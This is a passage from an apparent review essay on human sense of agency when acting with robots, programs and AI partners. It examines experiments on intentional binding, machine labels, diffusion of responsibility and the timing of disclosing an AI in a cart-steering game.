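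That conclusion rests on finding no difference between self and partner, which could also happen if the measure were insensitive. An exploratory analysis of the brain recordings gave a hint of such a problem. It suggested that people may disengage from the task earlier with a robot partner than with a human one. Still, if a machine label reliably removed binding, it should have done so here.

The shared-cursor experiment by Woolford and Suzuki supports the same conclusion. They had predicted that binding would be weakest with the program, but found no overall difference between acting alone, with a person and with the program. In 17 of the 22 human pairs in this analysis, one partner led more often than chance would easily explain. Leaders usually reported more agency than followers, and their binding was stronger by about three-quarters of a standard deviation.

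No such pattern appeared with the program. It always led, and all but two participants reported low agency with it, which left almost no variation for binding to correlate with. A program that sometimes let participants lead might have produced leaders and followers too, so this result doesn't show that people engage differently with machines.

Participants also found it harder to tell short delays from long ones when they shared the cursor. Their average estimates for real delays of 300 and 700 milliseconds were 314 and 682 when they acted alone, but 341 and 632 with the program and 387 and 661 with another person. Woolford and Suzuki suggest that people were less sure of when the shared action happened. If so, some apparent changes in binding in joint tasks may be changes in how precisely people judge timing.

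Together, these experiments make it unlikely that a machine label consistently affects binding. Obhi and Hall's result remains the best evidence for an effect, but it comes from a task where participants could observe almost nothing about the partner. When people can feel or see the partner's movements, those movements seem to affect binding more than the label does.

### Label and behaviour in one experiment

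Ratings give clearer results. *Sense of Joint Agency*, a 2025 paper by Jomura, Tamura and colleagues, separately varied who the partner was and who participants were told it was, and asked them about their sense of agency both as "we" and as "I". The 34 participants used joysticks to trace a circle with a shared cursor. One partner controlled its vertical position and the other its horizontal position, so neither could trace the circle alone. The experimenters rotated one partner's screen by 90 degrees so that both partners experienced their own axis as vertical.

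The human partner sat in another room. The program partner was a recording of a human partner's movements from the last practice trial, so it followed the same path every time. Each participant completed 50 trials with each partner, on separate days. Half of the participants were told the truth about their partner on both days. The other half were told the opposite on both days, so that they would not notice a mismatch by comparing the two days.

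After each trial, participants rated on a nine-point scale how far "we controlled the cursor", from "individual" to "shared". They then rated how much they had controlled it themselves, from "self" to "other". The researchers reversed the second scale so that a higher score meant more personal control.

At the end of each session, participants rated how human their partner had seemed. The label had a larger effect on this rating than the actual partner did, with a partial eta squared of 0.32 compared with 0.21. This statistic measures, from 0 to 1, how much of the variation a factor explains once the other factors are accounted for. The actual partner still had an effect, so participants also picked up on the movements themselves.

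People reported less joint agency when they were told that their partner was a program (partial eta squared = 0.12). Whether the partner actually was a program had no main effect. When the partner was the program, people who believed it was a person rated their joint agency 0.72 standard deviations higher than people who knew it was a program. When the partner was human, the label made no significant difference.

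Personal agency showed the opposite pattern, with a main effect of the actual partner but not of the label. On average, people felt less in control with the program than with the human partner, but the effect was smaller (partial eta squared = 0.05). The difference between the partners also varied with the label. No direct comparison between two conditions was significant, so the effect of the actual partner on personal agency deserves less confidence than the effect of the label on joint agency.

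### How large was the effect of the label?

The published coefficients allow a closer look. For a trial near the start of a session, the model predicts that hearing "program" instead of "human" changes the joint rating by

−1.21 + 0.139 × error, with a human partner

−1.30 + 0.034 × error, with the program

Here the error is the cursor's average distance from the circle in pixels. On a perfect trace, the label lowers the rating by more than a point with either partner. With an error of 10 pixels, which was the limit for a good score in practice, the label still lowers the rating by about one point with the program but no longer lowers it with the human partner. The full predictions at that error are as follows, with higher numbers meaning more agency.

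| Actual partner | Label | "We controlled it" | "I controlled it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| Human | Program | 6.5 | 4.4 |
| Program | Human | 7.0 | 4.1 |
| Program | Program | 6.1 | 4.5 |

The design cannot show whether the label matters only when the partner behaves like a program. The people who were told the truth supplied the first and last rows of the table, and the people who were told the opposite supplied the middle two, so any comparison of labels with the same partner also compares two groups of people. The joint ratings would fit equally well if the machine label lowered them by 0.4 points with either partner and the misinformed group gave ratings about 0.6 points higher overall. A difference between the groups could also explain the interaction for personal agency.

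Averaging over the two partners avoids this problem because everyone experienced both labels. The program label then lowers the joint rating by about 0.4 points and the personal rating by about 0.1. On a perfect trace, the drops are about 1.3 and 0.1 points. The experiment still does not rule out an effect of the label on personal agency. Among people with a human partner, one coefficient for this effect was −0.59 and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051).

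### A fall in the first ten trials

The effect of the label also changed during the session. When people knew they were working with a program, their joint agency started high and fell within about ten trials. It did not fall for people who believed the same recording was a person. Jomura and colleagues suggest that the "human" label helps people keep their first impression of acting together, though they say the reason is unclear.

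Changes in accuracy may be part of the explanation. The curves come from a statistical model in which the number of trials has a straight-line effect, so a steep early drop probably reflects how accurately people were tracing. For people who knew they were working with the program, the model predicts higher joint ratings when errors are larger, by about 0.05 points per pixel early in the session, so they would have reported less shared control as their tracing improved. Perhaps they noticed the partner mainly when their movements didn't match, and came to treat it as part of the equipment once they had learned its fixed path. People who thought their partner was human had a reason to keep reporting shared control.

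People might need some practice with a partner before their beliefs about it affect their sense of joint agency. An experiment that stopped after two or three trials could easily miss the effect of a label, which is a reason to run longer sessions.

### What the program and the scales leave open

The human partner could adapt to the participant, and the program could not. A person could slow down or correct a mistake, while the program was a recording that followed the same path whatever the participant did. This difference alone may explain why participants felt less personal agency with the program. If so, they might also feel less agency with a person who ignored them, but not with an AI that adapted well.

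The wording of the scales creates a different problem. People who have just learned that their partner is a program may find "we" an odd word for the pair, or hesitate to say they "shared" control with a recording. Their ratings would then fall even if the task felt the same. The personal agency scale ran from "self" to "other", so participants could not report that both partners had a lot of control. They also always answered the joint question first, which may have influenced how they understood the next one.

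### A partner that seems to adapt

In *Influence of a Partner's Behavioral Process on the Sense of Joint Agency*, a companion study from the same conference, Tamura, Jomura and colleagues looked at adaptation directly. In the earlier *Modulations of one’s sense of agency during human–machine interactions*, 28 people did a joint Simon task with a person, a servomotor or a humanoid robot, and according to Tamura and colleagues, the humanoid produced a stronger sense of agency than the servomotor. They wanted to know whether a partner's human-like behaviour would affect joint agency in a similar way to its appearance.

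Their 36 participants also traced a circle, but the cursor's position was a weighted average of the participant's input and a recording. The researchers told participants that they were working with a "partner", but not whether it was a human or a program. In some sets of 15 trials, the participant's share of control stayed at 0.75. In others, it rose steadily from 0 to 0.75 to give the impression that the partner was adapting to them. The researchers analysed only the last five trials of each set, when the share was always 0.75, so the controls being compared were identical.

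People who had seen the gradual change gave higher ratings on the scale from "independent" to "shared" control, by about two-thirds of a point out of nine. On a second scale, from "self" to "joint", the change had no significant effect of its own. In some sets, the share also rose slightly on one trial and fell slightly on the next to imitate human variability, but this had no clear effect on either rating.

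The gradual change did not make the partner seem more human, so it must have raised joint agency in some other way. Tamura and colleagues suggest that people felt more involved because they had to adjust more themselves. A simpler possibility is that people who begin with no control see the cursor move without them and learn that something else is moving it, while people who have 75% of the control from the start may hardly notice a partner. In that case the early trials would work much like a disclosure, because people would learn from them that they are sharing control.

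The more human people thought the partner was, the more joint agency they still reported, on both scales. This matches the effect of the label in the other tracing experiment, but here nobody manipulated the belief. People may feel they are acting together because they think the partner is human, or they may think it is human because the task feels shared.

People in the study also gave ratings closer to "joint" when they traced the circle badly. Tamura and colleagues suspect that people were sharing the blame for failures with their partner. A high joint rating is therefore not always a sign of good teamwork, and a label that lowers it might also make people take more of the blame.

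### "We did it" and "I did it"

A machine label weakens people's sense that "we did it" more reliably than their sense that "I did it". The main evidence is an experiment by Jomura and colleagues, who offer a plausible explanation. Personal agency depends heavily on how a person's own movements relate to the result, and a label does not change those movements. Joint agency depends more on what people think their partner is trying to do. A person can therefore stay fully confident in their own half of a circle but stop thinking of the other half as a teammate's work.

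Participants in these experiments knew from the start that they had a partner, so the label told them what kind of partner it was but did not reveal a new cause. This may explain why the label affected personal agency less than discounting might seem to predict. Someone who thinks they are playing alone and then hears about an AI learns both that they have a partner and that it is a machine, so their personal agency could fall much further.

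The labels in these experiments were "computer", "program" and "pre-programmed", which all suggest a partner that follows fixed instructions. "AI" could suggest a partner more like the intelligent, active robot in Stenzel's experiment. If people care mainly about whether a partner can act for itself, hearing that it is an AI might reduce joint agency less than hearing that it is a program.

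## Why a partner that could step in lowers felt control

In the tracing and shared-cursor experiments, the partner always contributed to the movement. A partner can also lower people's sense of control even when it does nothing, as long as it could have acted. This is called interfered agency. Psychologists connect it with *diffusion of responsibility*, people's tendency to feel less responsible and act less when others could act too. For example, witnesses to an emergency are less likely to help when they are in a crowd, and people put less effort into group tasks. *Social Agency as a continuum* suggests that a weaker sense of agency may underlie both effects, and also why people are more aggressive and take more risks in groups.

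### Harder choices

*Losing Control in Social Situations* (Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues, 2018) proposes that a partner lowers felt control by making it harder to decide when to act. Someone working alone only has to decide when to press a button. Someone with a partner also has to consider whether the partner will press first and how much risk the partner will take. These thoughts compete with the person's own decision, and people may take the added difficulty as a sign that they have less control over the action and its results. Some independent evidence supports this last step, since people report less agency when misleading cues disrupt their choice of response or when they have to hold more in working memory.

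Another possibility is that people shift the blame. If they claim less control to avoid responsibility for a bad result, the partner's presence should lower their ratings most after a heavy loss.

Discounting is harder to apply to these experiments, because participants see who acted on each trial, and the researchers analyse the trials on which the participant acted.

### A supposed human partner

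Beyer and colleagues invited people to the laboratory in pairs and told them that they would play a game together, one of them inside a brain scanner. In fact, each played separately, and a program made the partner's moves. A balloon inflated towards a pin, and players could stop it by pressing a button. They lost 1 to 30 points if they stopped it, with smaller losses for bigger balloons, and 80 to 99 if it burst. They lost nothing if the partner stopped it. After each trial, players rated their control over the number of points lost on a scale from 1 to 8.

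The 20 people in the scan analysis rated their control about half a point lower when the partner could have acted (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.95). They also gave lower ratings after heavier losses, but the partner's effect did not depend on the size of the loss, which is evidence against blame-shifting. *Beyond self-serving bias* (2017), an earlier experiment with the same kind of task, found that the brain's response to the result was also weaker when a partner could act, so the partner probably affects more than what people choose to report.

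The evidence for the harder-choices explanation is weaker. Brain areas that people use to think about other minds were more active when the partner could act. In one of these areas, the precuneus, higher activity went with lower ratings of control, but the link was not quite significant after correction for testing four regions (p = 0.068). A direct test found no significant evidence that precuneus activity explained the partner's effect on the ratings (p = 0.4).

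Earlier research had linked another region, the left angular gyrus, to difficult choices. Its activity also tended to rise as ratings fell. If a partner lowers felt control by making choices harder, the effect would likely appear in this region, but the region was no more active with a partner than without one. People who readily take another person's point of view did not show a larger drop in ratings either. The experiments therefore provide stronger evidence for the drop than for its cause.

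### A robot and a faulty pump

A robot partner can also lower people's sense of control. In Ciardo, De Tommaso and colleagues' *Reduced Sense of Agency in Human-Robot interaction*, 18 people played the balloon game opposite Cozmo, a small wheeled toy robot that could stop the balloon by tapping a cube. When people played alone, the robot moved away from its cube and went into sleep mode. When participants stopped the balloon themselves, they rated their control at 6.47 out of 8 if they were playing alone and 6.21 if the robot was awake.

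In *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency*, Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues (2020) repeated this with 30 new people and found almost the same drop in felt control, from 6.50 to 6.23. Participants lost slightly fewer points per trial with the robot, so worse results cannot explain the drop.

In another experiment, participants played with Cozmo on one day and with a person on another. The person worked for the researchers and was prompted through headphones to follow the same pattern of moves as the robot. Participants could see only the person's hand. Across 26 people, felt control dropped overall from 6.58 alone to 6.28 with a partner, with no reliable difference between human and robot. The published confidence interval suggests that the two drops differed by less than about 0.2 points. Participants knew which partner they had, so this is fairly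 good evidence that a robot lowers felt control about as much as a human does when both behave similarly.

Ciardo and colleagues also tested a device that people are unlikely to see as having intentions. They told 30 people that one of two air pumps was faulty and might stop inflating the balloon before it burst. Control ratings averaged 5.82 with the good pump and 5.72 with the faulty one, which was not a statistically significant difference. Ciardo and colleagues conclude that a partner lowers people's sense of agency only if they see it as an intentional agent.

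### Did people have less impact?

The pump is important because there is a simpler explanation for the drop. When a partner is ready to act, a person's own action makes less difference to the score. In Ciardo's game a burst cost about 90 points, and people lost about 10 when they stopped the balloon themselves, so acting alone saved them about 80. The robot's program had it act on 60% of joint trials if the participant had not acted by a late stage, and the participant then lost nothing. The average cost of never acting was therefore

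0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 90 = 36 points

With the robot awake, acting saved people only about 36 − 10 = 26 points. They caused the stop as surely as before but had less impact on their score. A lower rating might therefore be a sensible answer to the question "How much control did you feel over the outcome?", even if choosing was no harder.

The faulty pump stopped by itself on the same 60% of trials, so it reduced the value of acting as much as the robot did. If people's ratings depended only on how much their action saved them, the pump should have lowered those ratings equally.

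The comparison is too imprecise to settle this. Ciardo and colleagues studied the robot and the pump in separate experiments with different people, and they assessed each drop separately. They estimated a drop of 0.29 points for the robot and 0.09 for the pump. A rough calculation from the published statistics puts the difference between the drops at no more than 1.6 standard errors, below the usual significance threshold of about 2.

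Participants also stopped the balloon earlier with the faulty pump, and their ratings of control were lower throughout this experiment, even with the good pump. Ciardo and colleagues suggest that calling one pump faulty may have made the whole set-up seem unreliable. In the experiment with both partners, how lifelike or intelligent people found Cozmo did not predict their ratings of control. People may respond to any partner or device that could make their action unnecessary, whether or not they think it has intentions.

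### Bobby

Cozmo had a body and could tap a real cube. Ciardo and colleagues thought this might matter, because a program without a body cannot act on the physical world in the same way. Le and colleagues tested a partner with no body in their growing-circle task. This virtual partner, Bobby, was a smiling emoji on the screen next to the participant's own straight-faced one.

The rules were much like those of the balloon game. People lost fewer points the later they stopped the circle, but they lost the most if it turned red. Bobby was programmed to act on 30% of trials, and only after the circle had passed 80% of its maximum size. A message after each trial showed who had acted. The comparisons below use only the trials on which participants stopped the circle themselves, so Bobby never acted on them.

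The first experiment had 142 online participants, and its analysis included 123 of them. The second had 110 participants, and its analysis included 102. The second experiment also had a new condition in which Bobby appeared in the corner of the screen but, according to the instructions, was only watching. Each person completed 24 trials in every condition.

| Experiment and condition | Control rating (1–100) | Binding ratio | Trials on which people acted |
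|---|---|---|---|
| 1: alone | 68.7 | 0.98 | 82% |
| 1: Bobby could act | 63.5 | 0.91 | 68% |
| 2: alone | 71.6 | 0.89 | 83% |
| 2: Bobby only watched | 69.7 | 0.87 | 83% |
| 2: Bobby could act | 62.0 | 0.84 | 66% |

Control ratings fell when Bobby could act, by about 5 points in the first experiment (0.28 standard deviations, a small effect) and about 10 points in the second (0.58 standard deviations, a moderate effect).

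Bobby lowered the ratings only when it could act. When it just watched, they were less than 2 points below those for working alone. Le and colleagues also calculated a *Bayes factor*, which is how many times more likely the data are if there is a difference than if there is none. It was 0.19 here, so the data were about five times as likely if watching made no difference. Between Bobby watching and Bobby being able to act, it was 500 in favour of a difference. Participants saw the same face and name in both conditions, so knowing that a virtual partner is there does not seem to be enough to lower felt control.

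### Fewer actions, and perhaps worse ones

People stopped the circle less often when Bobby could act. They may have been waiting for Bobby to do it, as bystanders wait for somebody else to help. However, Bobby sometimes stopped the circle first, which would reduce the number of human stops even if people behaved exactly as they did alone.

In the first experiment, people working alone acted on 82% of trials. If they had behaved the same way with Bobby, they would have acted on 82% of the 70% of trials on which Bobby stayed passive, which is 58% of all trials. They would also have acted on some of the remaining trials by stopping the circle before Bobby did. The expected figure is therefore between 58% and 82%. The observed figures, 68% in the first experiment and 66% in the second, both fall within that range, so they do not show that people held back.

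Bobby's late interventions could also have affected the ratings. A person who waited until the circle was nearly at its limit risked Bobby stopping it first, and trials that Bobby stopped were left out of the analysis. The remaining trials may have included more early stops, which lost more points, and people report less control after bigger losses. Le and colleagues did not adjust for points lost when they compared the ratings.

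This probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because Beyer's and Ciardo's experiments accounted for losses and still found a drop. But it might have made the drop with Bobby look larger.

### Ratings down, binding up

Intentional binding changed in the opposite direction and was stronger when Bobby could act. The ratio differed by 0.07 in the first experiment and by 0.05 in the second, where 0.05 is about 50 milliseconds on a one-second gap. The ratios cannot be compared between experiments because the second used longer gaps.

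The evidence for this increase is much weaker than the evidence for the drop in ratings. The difference was statistically significant in both experiments, but the Bayes factor was only 2.31 in the first and 3 for the two combined. Le and colleagues follow the convention that values up to 3 are inconclusive.

It is also unclear whether Bobby's ability to act caused the increase. When Bobby only watched, the ratio was between the other two and did not differ significantly from either. Le and colleagues suggest that a partner must be able to act to affect binding, but their data support that requirement only for ratings.

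A combined analysis found that Bobby affected the two measures differently, but this adds little. The control ratings run up to 100 while the binding ratio stays close to 1, so the drop in ratings would produce that result almost by itself.

Le and colleagues offer two explanations for the increase, if it is real. One is that people had more choice with Bobby, since they could act or leave the job to their partner, and earlier research found stronger binding when people have more options. The other is that when someone else might act, people track their own actions more closely to distinguish them from the other's. Mental effort is a less likely cause, because an earlier study found that it weakens binding.

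The tones might also have affected the results. Participants working alone or under observation heard one tone if they stopped the circle and another if nobody did. When Bobby could act, a third tone marked Bobby's stops. Participants could therefore tell from the tone who had acted, and it also marked the start of the gap they had to reproduce. Listening to it more carefully could have changed their sense of timing without changing their sense of agency.

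Other research has also found that the two kinds of measure can differ, though they don't always move in opposite directions. The conference talk *Social agency* presented four studies in which people pressed a key and saw another person's hand respond. Believing that the interaction was live changed their explicit judgements but not their binding.

### Why binding did not disappear

Obhi and Hall found no binding when people believed that their partner was a computer, while people working with Bobby showed at least as much binding as they did alone. The feedback participants received could explain this difference. Obhi and Hall gave them random feedback about who had caused the tone, whereas Le and colleagues told them the truth. People who knew that they had stopped the circle had no reason to doubt that their keypress had caused the effect.

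Many of the other studies that found no binding looked at *vicarious agency*, a sense of agency over someone else's action. *Intentions with actions* (Roselli and Ciardo, 2022) describes it as something people experience with other humans but not with computers. Le and colleagues measured binding for people's own keypresses, so their results do not conflict with those findings.

How researchers present a machine could also matter. In *Observed non-humanoid robot actions induce vicarious agency when perceived as social actors*, Pascolini, Bayliss and colleagues had 112 people play a short game against a Cozmo robot before watching it press a key. Players slid a cube towards the robot and tried to pull it back before the robot tapped it. For one group, the robot appeared to move by itself and looked cheerful or disappointed after each turn. The other group could see an experimenter controlling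 it. Only the first group later showed binding for the robot's keypresses, and this binding was weaker than for their own keypresses or another person's.

The second group also saw the experimenter control the robot during the timing task, so what they saw then may have mattered as much as the earlier game. Still, seeing a human control the robot was not enough to produce binding, although the same people showed binding when the experimenter pressed the key by hand.

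Studies with more humanlike robots also suggest that perceived intentions matter. Roselli, Ciardo and colleagues (2022), in *Human-likeness and attribution of intentionality predict vicarious sense of agency*, found that people who more readily attributed intentions to robots showed stronger binding for a humanoid robot's actions. Navare, Ciardo and colleagues (2024), in *When performing actions with robots*, link people's sense of joint agency with a robot to the robot being presented as an intentional agent.

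Le and colleagues introduced Bobby in a way that encouraged people to see it as intentional. *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the researchers described Bobby as clearly artificial, but as a partner who would feel "sad" if nobody stopped the circle. This might have helped to keep binding intact, but it does not easily explain why binding would be stronger than when people worked alone, since in Pascolini's experiment even a human's actions produced no more binding than people's own. Le and colleagues also found that people's general tendency to see machines as humanlike predicted neither their binding nor their ratings of control.

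Woolford and Suzuki argue that binding mainly reflects how well people can predict movements. If so, there is no obvious reason for it to increase with Bobby either, because people pressed the same key in every condition and the circle changed colour after the same mix of gaps. The increase therefore remains hard to interpret, and a replication would be more useful than another explanation.

### The missing human comparison

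Le and colleagues' experiments measure the effect of having a virtual partner that can act, compared with having none or having one that only watches. They never presented Bobby as human or tested a human partner, so the experiments cannot show whether people would have felt more or less in control if they had believed that a person controlled the smiling emoji. Ciardo's comparison of a robot with a human suggests that the difference might be small, but a toy robot on a table may not seem like an AI on a screen.

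In a better test, researchers would keep the emoji and the 30% rule but tell some people that Bobby was an AI and others that Bobby was a person. If each group also had a condition in which Bobby only watched, the researchers could compare the effect of the label with the effect of the ability to act.

The timing of such a disclosure would matter, because thinking about what a partner might do can make a choice harder only if the person already knows about the partner. Someone who learns after a game that an AI could have stepped in made every decision without considering that possibility. If they then report less control, the cause must be something else, such as realising that the result might have been the same without them.

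## Told before or told after: the cartpole experiment

In their cart game, Boulard and colleagues compared players who knew about the AI from the start with players who heard about it only afterwards. They mainly wanted to know whether people without technical training could learn to steer an AI system that nobody had explained to them. Their design is also well suited to studying the effect of disclosure, which was a side question, but they did not publish the answers most relevant to it.

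### A slalom for two players

The players had to get the cart to the right of each blue gate and to the left of each red one. They lost if the pole fell or the cart left the screen. The first level had 4 gates. Later levels had 8 and then 12, and added slopes, gusts of wind and bumps in the road. A team moved up a level after three wins in a row.

Boulard and colleagues recruited 22 pairs and gave each player half the information. The *influencer* sat with the researchers and used a keyboard to move and resize the two circles, but could not see the gates. The *coach* joined by video call and could see the gates and the score, but not the circles. The two had to talk constantly, which gave the researchers a running record of what the players thought was happening.

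Over 710,000 steps of reinforcement learning, a method in which a program improves by trial and error, the AI model had learned to keep the pole upright. The researchers did not train it fully, so it had not learned where the screen ended and could drive the cart off the edge.

The circles attracted the cart, but many players thought the circles repelled it. When an influencer enlarged the right-hand circle, the cart first moved right, the pole tipped left, and the model drove the cart left to get back under it. Players saw the cart move away from the bigger circle and learned to steer as if the circles repelled it. Much of what they thought was the circles' effect was therefore the model's response to the circles.

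### When the players heard about the AI

At the start of the session, the researchers told 11 of the pairs that the cart was an autonomous agent with an AI-based model. They did not explain the model's goal or how the circles worked. Every pair then watched three games in which the circles stayed still, and had 30 minutes to play, including any pauses to discuss tactics.

Afterwards, the researchers interviewed the players separately and asked whether they felt they had an impact on the cart. They then reunited each pair, went through screenshots of important moments, and brought up the AI, which the other 11 pairs hadn't known about. Finally, they asked about the AI's effect on the players' feeling of having an impact.

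In the separate interviews, half of the players knew about the AI and half did not, so a difference between the groups would show the effect of playing with that knowledge. The players who had not known then answered a similar question minutes after learning about the AI, so their two answers could also be compared.

This before-and-after comparison has some weaknesses. The players had just looked at screenshots of their successes and failures, and Oishi and colleagues found that knowing the outcome can itself change how much control people report. The players also answered in front of their partner, and the question was worded as if the AI ought to have made a difference.

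### How the program chose each move

On some steps the cart moved at random. On all the others, the program multiplied the model's preference for each direction by the circles' preference for it and chose the direction with the larger product:

score of a direction = model's preference × circles' preference

Suppose, for illustration, that the model gives left a weight of 0.7 and right 0.3, while the circles give left 0.4 and right 0.6. Left scores 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 and right scores 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, so the cart goes left and the player's input has no effect on that step. If the player enlarges the right-hand circle until the circles give left 0.2 and right 0.8, left scores 0.14 and right scores 0.24, so the cart goes right.

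The original, weaker pull would also have worked if the model's preferences had been nearly equal. With preferences of 0.52 and 0.48, left scores 0.21 and right scores 0.29. So the same circles could move the cart at one moment and not the next, depending on model preferences that the player could not see.

Each circle contributed to the circles' preference according to its position and size:

contribution = √(direction × closeness) × speed weight × size

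The closeness weight is larger when the circle is nearer to the cart, and the speed weight depends on how the cart is already moving. A circle's contribution doubles if its size doubles or if its closeness weight quadruples.

### Real influence

The program logged the reason for each of the cart's moves. Across teams, the circles made the cart move against the model on 4% to 18% of steps. The cart followed the model on 69% to 82% of steps and moved at random on 13% or 14%. In 19 of the 21 teams with usable logs, random moves were more common than moves where the player overrode the model.

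These figures understate the players' influence. If the player and the model favoured the same direction, the program counted the step as the model's. Each successful pull also changed the cart's position and the tilt of the pole, which changed what the model did next.

Test runs with fixed circles are better evidence of what the circles could do. With small circles or none, the cart always left the screen, and with large ones the pole always fell. Games lasted longest with medium circles, and the cart left the screen in 6 of those 10 runs. The size of the circles could therefore determine how a game ended even when nobody was touching them.

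Teams that overrode the model more often did not perform better. Boulard and colleagues report no correlation between the circles' share of steps and a team's performance. Recalculating it from their figures gives a rank correlation of about −0.44, meaning that better teams tended to override the model less, but with only 21 teams this is barely statistically significant.

The best team passed 11.3 gates in a row on average while overriding the model on 4.8% of steps. Its influencer had noticed that the cart went to the gates by itself if the circles were a good size. Another pair passed 12 gates on their first attempt without changing the circles. Once they began to experiment, they passed at most one gate in a row until their last attempt, when they passed three.

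### Felt influence

Of the 22 influencers, 20 reported feeling that they had an effect on the cart. The circles did affect it, but some influencers had been less certain during the game. One, who had known about the AI from the start and whose team passed 103 gates in all, more than any other team, said, "I don't think I control anything." Another, who had not known about the AI from the start, said that the cart was moving by itself because of "some factor I don't know what it is".

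Boulard and colleagues quote nine influencers who had doubts or difficulties like these, and six of the nine did not yet know about the AI. They chose the quotations as illustrations, so the split does not show that uninformed players had more doubts.

A yes-or-no count is also a poor way to compare the two groups, because almost everyone said yes. Boulard and colleagues do not say which group the two exceptions were in. Even if both were in the same group, the result would be 9 of 11 against 11 of 11, and a split that uneven would happen by chance nearly half the time. A rating of *how much* impact players felt could have shown a difference that this count would miss.

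### Did the early news affect performance?

Boulard and colleagues observed no difference in performance between the teams that knew about the AI and those that did not. They give no separate averages for the two groups, so the averages in the table below are calculated from their figures for each team. The table leaves out one team that was told late, because its logs were missing. "Gates in a row" is the average number of gates a team passed before the pole fell or the cart left the screen.

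| | Told before (11 teams) | Told after (10 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Gates in a row, mean | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| Gates in a row, median | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Share of gates passed, mean | 66% | 59% |
| Minutes of actual play, mean | 16.7 | 15.2 |
| Steps on which the circles overrode the model, mean | 8.8% | 9.5% |

The groups look similar, but teams varied so much that the experiment could easily have missed a large effect. Team averages ranged from 0.3 to 11.3 gates in a row. The difference between the two group means is 0.4 gates, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2.3 to +3.1. Knowing about the AI might have lowered a team's average by about two gates or raised it by about three, when the average team passed only about three in a row. To have an 80% chance of being detected in an experiment of this size, an effect would have to be almost four gates.

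The best team, which heard about the AI only afterwards, also has a large influence on the result. Without it, the late-told group's mean falls from 2.7 to 1.8 gates, and the early-told teams lead by 1.4. Chance could still easily produce a difference of that size.

Performance would be a weak guide to the sense of impact even with many more teams. A pair could do well by leaving the circles almost alone, and might then feel that they had little effect on the cart. Another pair could struggle against the model for half an hour and keep losing, yet be quite sure that they were affecting the cart.

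The announcement also gave players little useful information. If the researchers had explained that the model moved the cart to keep it under the pole, players might have understood sooner why the circles seemed to repel the cart. The similar scores are therefore evidence about the effect of a bare announcement, and provide little evidence of what a useful explanation would do.

### The unreported answers

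Boulard and colleagues asked all 44 players a final question about whether the AI's existence had changed their feeling of impact, but do not report the answers. No published version or follow-up with the answers seems to have appeared, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether learning about the AI reduced people's sense of impact.

The answers would still be useful, especially those of the 11 late-told influencers, who had already said in private whether they felt they had an impact. If several of them changed their answers after hearing about the AI, that would be direct evidence that people revise their judgement of a finished task. If they didn't, it might be because they had felt the circles work and saw no conflict between their own influence and the model's.

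### Fifteen players or twenty-one?

Boulard and colleagues report that most of the 22 informed players forgot about the AI while playing, but they give the number as 15 in the introduction and 21 in the discussion. They do not explain the difference.

Boulard and colleagues explain the forgetting by saying that players were busy manipulating the circles. Whether 21 or 15 players forgot matters for testing this explanation, because half of the informed players were coaches, who never touched the circles. If 21 forgot, at least 10 of the 11 coaches did, so people can forget about an AI even when they aren't operating the controls. If only 15 forgot, the seven who remembered might all have been coaches. In that case, every influencer but only four coaches forgot, which would strongly support the explanation. Boulard and colleagues do not report how many coaches and how many influencers forgot.

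It is also unclear what "forgot" means here. The interviewers asked informed players whether they had thought about the AI playing alongside them. Someone who answered no may have been concentrating on the gates without forgetting that the AI was there. Pairs answered this question together, so one player's answer may have influenced the other's.

### Can activity crowd out a label?

Other experiments have tested how much an AI label matters once people are busy with a task. None of them measured the sense of impact, but they can show whether being busy generally makes people disregard what they have been told.

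An experiment on computer mice gives the idea some support. Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary mouse. In one round the students wrongly believed that AI was smoothing and speeding up the cursor, and in another that AI was adjusting it to signals from their body. They expected to perform much better with the two "AI" mice (5.6 for both, on a scale from 1 to 7) than with the plain one (3.6). Over 225 clicks with each mouse, their speed and accuracy did not differ reliably, and neither did their workload ratings afterwards. Usability ratings were about 10 points out of 100 lower for the body-signal mouse, but statistical tests gave conflicting results on whether this was more than chance.

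Although the label had little effect on the students' ratings, they had not forgotten it. In interviews at the end, most said that they had noticed some AI support, and one was pleased at not having to make such large hand movements. Similarly, a cartpole player who never thought about the AI during the game might readily describe its effects once an interviewer brought it up.

In other tasks the label's effect lasted. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, told people that an AI was adapting word puzzles to them when nothing was adapting. People who believed this expected to do better, and after solving the puzzles they still thought they had done better, although they made about as many errors. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023), people performed better and responded faster with a fake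 AI even when the researchers had told them to expect poor performance. Because the label changed how fast people responded, it must have affected them during the task.

People can also keep acting on a label for a long time if it stays in view. In an online experiment reported in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people bargained in groups of three over how to split 12 points. They were kept busy, with at most two minutes per round and points that lost value every second. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", although all were human. In mixed groups, players with the AI label earned about 18% less, and the gap showed little sign of changing over ten rounds. Only 84 people failed a check on the labels at the end, and the researchers excluded them, so the result describes people who remembered the labels.

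The difference from the cart game may be that the bargainers could use the label. They had to decide whom to deal with and what to offer, and the label seemed relevant to both. A cart player who remembered the AI still had to work out by trial and error what the circles did.

People may also remember a label without caring about it. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, told people whether a computer game had been designed by a human working with an AI or by an AI on its own. People later recalled this correctly for 92.8% of games, but the information did not change how much more they would pay for the AI's games than for the human ones. So if being told about the AI made no difference to the cart players, that would not show they had forgotten it.

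### Other reasons the news might change little

All pairs had first watched three games in which the cart moved without their help. As in the earlier example of discounting, they may therefore have learned little from the announcement.

Continuous activity may also support people's sense of control, whether or not they remember the AI. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* recommends letting operators keep steering an automated machine, even if it does not follow all of their input, while using the automation to improve their results. Similarly, cart players could move the circles at any time, and the cart often responded.

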